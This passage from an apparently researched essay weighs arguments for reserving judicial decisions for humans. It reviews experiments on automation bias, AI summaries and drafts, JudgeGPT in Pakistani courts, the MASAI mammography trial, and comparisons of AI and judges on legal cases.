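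Huq also doubts that human decisions show people more respect. In a mass system, a claimant may have to lay out her failings before a hurried official who takes a dislike to her, and a machine might be less humiliating. He suspects that the wish to deal with a human being is closer to an aesthetic preference, and that our children may not share it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, likewise suggests that the public may one day call for decisions by AI. If legitimacy means public acceptance, a line based on it will move as opinion changes, just as a line based on accuracy moves as error rates change.

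Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flaws in human judgement do not mean a machine's must be better, since decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the right to a human decision has failed on all its rationales, including dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency by other means. One might be the right that Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose in *The Right to Contest AI*, which would let people challenge an AI decision through a procedure modelled on due process. Shany (2023) finds that recognition of new human rights has depended in practice on broad political support as well as on moral claims and an analysis of the problem. A right to a human decision could therefore become established without meeting Huq's objections.

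Huq himself makes an exception for decisions with an ethical or normative component, which he considers unsuitable for machines, and he says that many questions in civil and criminal adjudication have one. However, he presents this as a technical limit of the machine learning of 2020, which predicted outcomes from past data. Today's models can write a plausible moral argument, so anyone who relies on the exception now has to explain what they still lack.

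He also argues only against a right that individuals could enforce. He accepts that human decisions can be useful to an institution, for instance by keeping legal standards open to revision. A court can reserve decisions about credibility for its judges on that basis without claiming that every litigant is entitled to have a human make them.

### Accountability and one's own reasons

A court can discipline a judge and a hospital can dismiss a doctor, but nobody can hold a program to account in the same way. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for every decision. It is a weaker reason to reserve particular tasks for people, because people regularly answer for work they did not do, as a chief executive does for financial statements that someone else prepared.

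Accountability means little if a professional lacks what she needs to explain her decision. Hill calls this shortfall a formation–authorisation gap, meaning the difference between the grounds a sound commitment requires and those that the person approving it can find, understand and challenge. He notes that the gap long predates AI and that both simple and complicated processes can hide a decisive assumption. Accountability therefore supports a rule about what the professional must be able to see and explain. Such a rule might let AI perform a step, provided that she receives its sources and uncertainties in full.

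A stricter requirement is that professionals give their own reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to analyse the transcript and documents in an unemployment-benefit appeal and recommend a ruling, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees only has to sign the decision. One who disagrees has to revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy. Even if disagreeing brought no extra work or investigation, the reasons given to the claimant would still come from the program, and the referee would at most have adopted them afterwards.

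Huq objects that the law demands reasons much less often than people suppose. Judges rule on objections to evidence without explanation, and the US Supreme Court normally gives none when it declines to hear a case. He also argues that an algorithm embodies reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its aims and data. A claimant might also prefer clear reasons from a machine to muddled ones from a judge. I find these arguments persuasive for routine rulings, but less so for a finding that the claimant was not telling the truth, because the law already requires an explanation for such a finding and trying to write one can change the judge's mind.

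### Independence among judges

PIP appeals go to a panel of three partly so that members can correct one another, which works only if they do not all make the same mistakes. If each member judges independently and is right 80% of the time, a majority will be right 89.6% of the time. If all three instead adopt the view of a program that is right 85% of the time, the panel's accuracy falls to 85%, even though the program is more accurate than any individual member.

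A program that was right 95% of the time would improve the panel, so this argument holds if the AI is more accurate than each expert but fails if it is more accurate than the group. If the Upper Tribunal relied on the same model as the panels it reviews, it might also repeat their errors instead of catching them. Using a different model may not prevent this. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models in which the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

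To a claimant, though, independence can make the outcome seem a matter of chance. Genn and Thomas's panels were independent, and the boy's benefit depended on which one heard the case. Shared errors also have one advantage, as Huq notes when discussing bias, because a central authority can correct a fault in one machine more easily than the same fault in hundreds of officials. Independence is therefore worth protecting where several people's judgements are combined or where one body reviews another's, but it does little for a claimant whose case goes to a single judge with no effective appeal.

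### Keeping the skill to do without AI

Someone has to recognise when the AI is wrong and carry on when it is unavailable. Wu and colleagues point out that the tasks easiest to delegate are frequent, well defined and easy to verify, and that these are also the tasks through which junior staff develop the judgement to evaluate harder work. The checking formula would thus hand over the training ground first. It also takes d as given, when d may depend on the checker having once done the job herself. (How much skill professionals actually lose is a matter for the evidence from medicine, aviation and accounting.)

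The best objection is that current claimants would pay to preserve expertise for the future. In the first example, each set of records the judge reads unaided costs £320 instead of £130. Having her read the records unaided in one case in ten would add an average of £19 per case and might keep her in practice, and a trainee could do more. Preserving skill is therefore a better argument for regular unaided work than for banning AI from a task altogether. The argument also depends on the AI's accuracy more than it first appears to, because it weakens if the AI becomes so reliable that nobody needs a human backup.

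### The objection that tasks do not separate

All these principles assume that a rule can give one task to AI without changing the others. Engineers made the same assumption in a method that grew out of a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Designers list what people do better and what machines do better, then divide the work accordingly. Such lists later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", according to *The ironies of human factors* (2025).

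*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problems with this approach, mainly in factories and power stations and on flight decks. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. These are often the hardest parts of the job, and doing the easy parts used to prepare the operator for them. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has had no such preparation.

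Bainbridge is equally doubtful about leaving the operator to monitor the machine. Experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she asks how the operator is supposed to tell which decisions to accept, which she calls "an impossible task". In the checking formula, d may fall as the AI improves, because a checker who rarely finds an error stops looking carefully.

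Not all of this applies to judges. An operator may have seconds to act, while a judge can adjourn and reopen the file, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. She also suggested remedies, such as a short period of manual control in every shift or practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. I think her point about preparation applies fully to judges. A judge who reads the whole file learns more than the facts that end up in her notes, and she brings that knowledge to the hearing. If a program reads the file for her, she is still formally responsible for assessing credibility, but she knows less about the case when she does it.

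Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, go further and reject the question of who does what. Automation, they argue, changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so designers should ask instead how people and machines can get along. *Function Allocation Myths, Process and Emerging Methods* argues that designers must still divide tasks between people and machines if full automation is either not mandatory or not achievable. A court that wants some help from AI is in that position, because nothing obliges it to automate its decisions fully. The court therefore still has to draw a line, but Dekker and Woods's argument means that it cannot judge the line by the permitted task alone.

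Green makes a related criticism of laws that let governments use algorithms only if a person oversees them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most research finds that people cannot provide the oversight such policies require, whether against errors, bias or inflexibility. The requirement also does harm by making risky systems look safe and letting vendors and policymakers escape responsibility for them. In terms of the formula, the policies are written as if d were high, but nobody has measured it.

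This is a strong argument against a signature rule. It has less force against a reserved task, since a judge who assesses credibility without AI has no AI assessment to oversee. But permitted tasks still need checking, and Green's objection applies to that checking. If English judges may use AI summaries provided that they verify them, the safeguard depends on how well they do so. Replacing the human checker with a deterministic one, as Tan recommends, helps only where someone can write the specification.

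Another reply is to change the order of the work. Wu and colleagues discuss a social survey in which AI conducts the interviews. They want researchers to do the initial design and coding themselves, because people anchor on an AI's version and may approve it without checking it properly. But in their table of who does what, the AI makes the initial pass over the responses.

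## Experiments on whether permitted help changes the reserved judgement

Wu and colleagues worry that people anchor on an AI's version of a task and then approve it without proper checking. Experimenters can measure this by giving some people AI help and others none, or by deliberately making the help wrong. If the help changes the judgement, a rule that permits the help but reserves the judgement doesn't fully separate them.

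### From analysing to choosing

The oldest evidence comes from engineering. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, in which people worked with different amounts of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, using the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues. A condition counted as more automated if the machine did more within a function or took on a later one. They then correlated this ranking with the ranking of people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

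More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over manually (−0.34). In six of the experiments, which compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also helped to choose an action, the figures were 0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 when it broke down. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once automation moves from analysing to choosing. That would be encouraging for courts, since most of their rules limit assistance at that point or earlier.

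The jump is less certain than the rank correlation of −0.90 makes it look. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis's team ran both. The correlation also measures how consistently performance declined, not by how much. Judges have more reason to fear a misleading summary than a breakdown, because an operator who must take over by hand knows that the machine has stopped, while a judge has no such warning that a summary is misleading.

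Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested for it. The trade-off is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall further. The dispute is about what happens when automation fails, but help with analysis might also shift a judgement when everything works as intended.

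### Summaries and highlighting

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, asked 206 law students to find particular passages in legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and to judge the quality of each complaint. Each student had a one-sentence AI summary, passages highlighted by AI, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by about 30% with no measurable loss of quality. The summary had no measurable effect, and students who had both saved less time than those who had highlighting alone.

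This is the most reassuring result for permitted help in legal work, but the summary was a single sentence and the students had the complaint in front of them. A three-page summary of a four-hundred-page file could influence a reader far more, and the reader would be much less likely to go back to the original.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than those who saw none. The participants had no file they were obliged to read, so the result does not show that a summary would persuade a conscientious judge.

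Language models can slant a text without being asked to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that models changed the framing of a text, measured by its sentiment, in about 22% of cases, and gave too much weight to its beginning in about 6%. Newer models may do better, and a change of sentiment need not affect a decision. But if a summary turned a neutral reference to a claimant's "difficulty" with cooking into an "alleged difficulty", a check for factual errors would miss it.

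Without an AI summary, however, clinicians may not have time to read the notes carefully. Clinicians who wrote summaries of simulated patient records for *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* took over seven minutes to read and absorb the notes, and a standard appointment with a family doctor in England lasts ten minutes. Clinicians in that study also rated the summaries. Neither that study nor the study of framing tested whether the summaries led to different decisions, which is the main gap in the evidence on summarising.

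### Drafts that carry an opinion

A court that permits AI to draft but reserves the decision for the judge assumes that a judge can use AI-drafted wording without adopting the view it expresses. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an AI assistant that suggested continuations of their text, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

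Five hundred independent raters judged what people wrote. Those who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote unaided, and their writing shifted by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, an effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant had an effect of 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

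Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task shifted their writing by 0.34 standard deviations. Most participants didn't notice the slant. Only 10% thought the suggestions unbalanced when they favoured the participant's own side, compared with 30% when they favoured the other side. A judge would therefore find it hardest to spot a bias that agreed with her first impression of the claimant.

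The researchers made the slant as strong as they could and chose a subject on which they expected few people to have entrenched views. They had no group that read the same arguments from a human, so the effect may have little to do with AI as such. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now outdated, but the later experiment on search summaries found a shift in the same direction, and better prose seems unlikely to make a draft less persuasive.

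### Suggested labels and independent review

There is no answer key for assessing credibility, or for much of the work in the social sciences, where researchers read interviews and label their themes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 crowdworkers for a task of this kind. In the main experiment, the workers read excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if three of them chose it.

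Without help, the annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen for the same excerpts. When they could see GPT-4's labels and were free to reject them, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. One version stated that the suggestions came from AI, and people still accepted them. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

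The suggestions changed what a researcher would have concluded. The unaided group gave one label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, to 4 of 200 excerpts, while a group that saw suggestions gave it to 19. That moved the label from the rarest motive in its category to a tie for second most common.

People who saw the suggestions felt more confident but took longer, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task, so inattention is a poor explanation.

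The experiment also shows that testing an AI tool against the judgements of people who have seen its output can inflate its score. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored an average of 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. A court would have the same problem if it tested a tool by counting how often its judges agreed with output they had just read.

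The study can't rule out that some of GPT-4's labels were better than the ones people would have chosen. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than experts.

### Wrong suggestions given to doctors

Experts do follow wrong suggestions, at least in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

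| Radiologist's experience | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm done by the wrong ones, because it also includes any help they got from the right ones.

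*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that problem by comparing readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways, looking for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in the arteries. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. Both studies suggest that experience protects people, but their results differ on whether it protects them completely.

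Later work has used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers planted serious mistakes in some of the other group's. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI beforehand, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, but it evidently didn't fully protect them from the mistakes.

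*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Corrections against new errors

An experiment with planted errors measures how vulnerable people are to a tool's mistakes. Whether the tool does harm overall also depends on how often it is wrong and how many human mistakes it corrects when it is right.

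In some trials, AI help improved many more judgements than it worsened. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI's help. The pathologists had been wrong without AI and were right with it in 477 cases (9.1%). Their diagnoses became less accurate in 32 cases (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Other trials found less benefit. *AI Consilium* describes one by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their treatment decisions but took them more time. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

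*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that retrieves documents and cites them, which makes it the closest medical parallel to legal research. The study gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

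Citations made a large difference to which advice the physicians followed. When they had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, and a wrong answer with apparent support may simply have been more plausible. Still, these physicians had already committed to an answer and were looking at the sources, which is roughly what courts ask of judges who use AI for research, and in 15 cases they gave up a right answer after thinking a source supported a wrong one.

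The physicians' behaviour gives a rough idea of how good a tool has to be. They adopted the assistant's right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and abandoned their own right answer in 35.4% of the cases where it was wrong. Suppose that other experts would do the same, and that experts and AI make their mistakes independently. If the AI is right with probability a and the unaided expert with probability h, the advice improves accuracy when

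0.643 × a(1 − h) > 0.354 × (1 − a)h

An expert who is right 70.8% of the time, as these physicians were, gains from any tool that is right more than 57% of the time. An expert who is right 90% of the time gains only from a tool that is right more than 83% of the time, because she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the benefit would disappear if each new error did more than 4.8 times as much harm as each correction did good.

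Like the checking formula, this calculation is no use for deciding whether to believe a claimant. In those cases, an experiment can show that AI changed the judges' decisions but not whether it made them more accurate.

### Judges with risk scores and JudgeGPT

Many American courts give judges a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and conclude that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing, and that judges often override them. Nielsen and colleagues describe two randomized trials. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a score had little impact on judges' decisions over 30 months. In Polk County, Iowa, a score shifted some decisions towards more lenient release conditions and others towards harsher ones.

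These risk scores seem to have moved judges less than suggested labels moved annotators, although the engineers' account implies that they should be riskier than help with analysis because they bear directly on the judge's decision. One likely reason is that judges have information the scores lack, and aims other than prediction, such as deterrence. A score also comes without an argument that a judge could use in her reasons for the decision. A language model can supply one, so the effect of risk scores may be a poor guide to its influence.

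The largest experiment with judges and a language model took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions as well as statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to one of three groups. One received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT submitted about 212 more prompts each than the group without the tool, while those given JudgeGPT and the general course submitted about 25 more.

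Courts where more judges had received the tool and its training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure the increase was 6.3%, or about 1,850 cases a year per district. Appeals did not become more frequent. This result comes from comparing districts over a single year after the training, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of individual judges. The researchers also had GPT compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the experiment. It preferred the later one about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and training, and 42% for those without the tool. (Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with GPT about as often as they agreed with each other.)

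None of these measures shows whether JudgeGPT changed who won. Appeals are weak evidence because litigants may lack the money or hope to appeal, and higher courts have not yet had time to reverse many decisions. Measuring an effect on outcomes would have required judges to decide the same cases with and without the tool.

In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the point and wanted help with the wording. In the remaining fifth, judges asked the program to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from them. Most of the courts discussed earlier would reserve those tasks for judges.

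JudgeGPT did not enforce such a boundary, because its hidden instructions were to help with "all of his/her work", including drafting. Training led judges to use the tool more for improving text and summarising, and less for open-ended legal questions, where they had been taught that it was likely to make things up. This suggests that teaching people where a boundary lies may help to maintain it.

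### The permitted steps of the benefit appeal

For the judge in the benefit appeal, the safest help is probably the kind that sends her to the source. If a program highlights passages, she still has to read them and decide for herself what they mean. The evidence for this is one experiment with law students on a narrow task. A program that highlights the wrong passages could still mislead her. Indexing, transcribing, translating and building chronologies work in a similar way, but none of these experiments tested them.

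A list of inconsistencies in the claimant's evidence is riskier, even though it looks like document analysis. It gives the decision-maker possible answers to the question the rule reserves for her, much as the suggested labels did for the annotators. A draft of her reasons does the same at greater length. The risk from legal research is in between, because retrieval with citations made physicians more accurate overall but misled them when a source appeared to support a wrong answer.

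Long summaries are the most important untested case, because so many courts permit them. Researchers could borrow the design of *First Impressions* (2026), which shows shoppers product descriptions, customer reviews and AI summaries in stages to separate the influence of each, and includes cases where the summary and the reviews conflict. Genn and Thomas have already shown that many tribunal panels can decide the same appeal. In a new experiment, some panels could receive the file alone and others the file with an AI summary, perhaps one that leaves out the psychiatrist's letter.

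Such an experiment would need nearly 400 panels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of ten percentage points, assuming half the panels allow the appeal without a summary. With 66 panels in total, as in the original study, it would have the same chance of detecting a shift of about 35 points.

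## Experiments on dividing work between experts and AI

Researchers have to test people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task to find out how a boundary affects accuracy. The checking formula left out AI working alone. If AI alone would have been the most accurate, a rule that reserves the task for a person lowers accuracy, and anyone who defends the rule should know by how much.

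### People and AI together against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It measured differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

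A court that will never let AI decide a case by itself can reasonably use the first figure, but a hospital that could automate a scan reading needs the second. The second comparison is a little harsh because nobody knows in advance which of the two will do better, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, there was a gain (g = 0.19). The gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose the final answer.

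Having the last word means judging, case by case, whether to trust the AI. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for three different tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

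People who were good at identifying birds could apparently also tell when the AI had got one wrong, whereas people judging the reviews, who were close to guessing, overruled it when it was right. Across the experiments, combining people with AI likewise improved performance when people were better alone (g = 0.46) and worsened it when AI was better alone (g = −0.54). If that explanation is right, giving people the final say will reduce accuracy on more and more tasks as AI improves.

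Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and extracts their results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). On decision tasks, AI alone now clearly outperformed people alone. The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

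Neither analysis contains much direct evidence about task-level boundaries. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks to people and AI in advance, and their average result (g = 0.22) was far too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without. That is encouraging for anyone setting such boundaries, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

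### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how experts go wrong when they make the final decision. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the right answer.

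The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards them. The predictions improved their readings when they were confident and worsened them when they were uncertain. Access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make the radiologists more accurate on average.

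Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own reading, which by itself would only have wasted some of the benefit. They also treated the estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read. Suppose that half of such patients have a condition, and that the radiologist and the AI each put the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, because of the same shadow. The combined probability is still 80%, but treating the two estimates as independent would multiply the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A judge who reads a file and then sees a program's assessment of the same file could easily make this mistake.

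The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray, given these habits, the cost of radiologists' time and the AI's estimate. They would send most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI, so the recommendation depends on errors that training might reduce.

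Experience with a tool changes how radiologists treat it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned how much to trust the AI, or they may have started checking the scans less carefully.

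### From two human readers to one

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the strongest test of using AI to change that arrangement. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022 the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

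In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they could see the marks only by turning them on at the end of the reading, which made this a partial commit-first rule. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

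| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and the cancer detection rate was 29% higher, with no significant increase in false alarms. Single reading could still have missed dangerous cancers, which would show up as interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

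Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it did so narrowly, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the rest would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The trial also removed a reader and added the AI's marks at the same time, so the effect of each change is unknown. It used one AI system in one country, which matters because the accuracy of such systems varies widely between settings, according to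 *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

In MASAI, a radiologist read every woman's mammogram. A Spanish trial, described in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, let AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The researchers applied both this method and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI method can greatly reduce radiologists' workload. The two methods together found 252 cancers, of which the AI method missed 24 and double reading missed 54. Of the 24 cancers that only double reading found, 11 were in women the AI had cleared as low risk without a radiologist reading their images.

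### AI alone against doctors and judges

AI alone now does better than professionals on some tasks reserved for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which GPT-4, a model long since superseded, scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 74% without it and 76% with it. In written cases, however, someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. Test conditions matter in mammography too. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI outperformed radiologists in laboratory reading studies but only matched them on images from ordinary screening.

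For judges, the best comparisons come from giving AI the same invented cases that researchers had earlier given to real judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, used a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided. The original researchers had varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction. The judges responded to sympathy and showed no measurable response to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite, much as law students had. When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges. (The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summary.)

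The follow-up used a more ordinary dispute, over which state's law governed a woman's damages for $750,000 in injuries from a car accident. Nebraska law allowed the full amount, while Kansas law capped damages at $250,000. Some judges had to apply a Wyoming rule that selects the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply a South Dakota standard that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both parties lived. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, found that GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges gave it 52% of the time.

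Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, because the South Dakota standard leaves room for other answers. The Wyoming rule is a fairer test. If the four Wyoming versions of the case count equally, Posner and Saran's figures imply that the judges followed the rule about 77% of the time. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Even so, AI is now better than these judges were at applying a clear legal rule to settled facts.

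The facts were settled because the case file included an earlier judge's findings. Neither experiment tested finding facts or assessing credibility, the tasks that courts most consistently reserve for humans.

Evidence on written reasoning is more mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% on the knowledge test, but the models' legal reasoning in written rulings was right less than 40% of the time. Newer models probably do better. Posner and Saran judged all of the GPT-5 opinions they read to be clear and accurate. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found almost no relationship, in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, between whether a model predicted the right outcome and how comprehensive its reasoning was. But the human raters barely agreed with one another about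 comprehensiveness, so their ratings may have been too noisy to show a real relationship.

Consistency also has a downside. In the car-accident case, GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, perhaps because it always favoured the state where the parties lived. If every court used GPT-4.1, they would all make the same error.

### Dividing by task or by case

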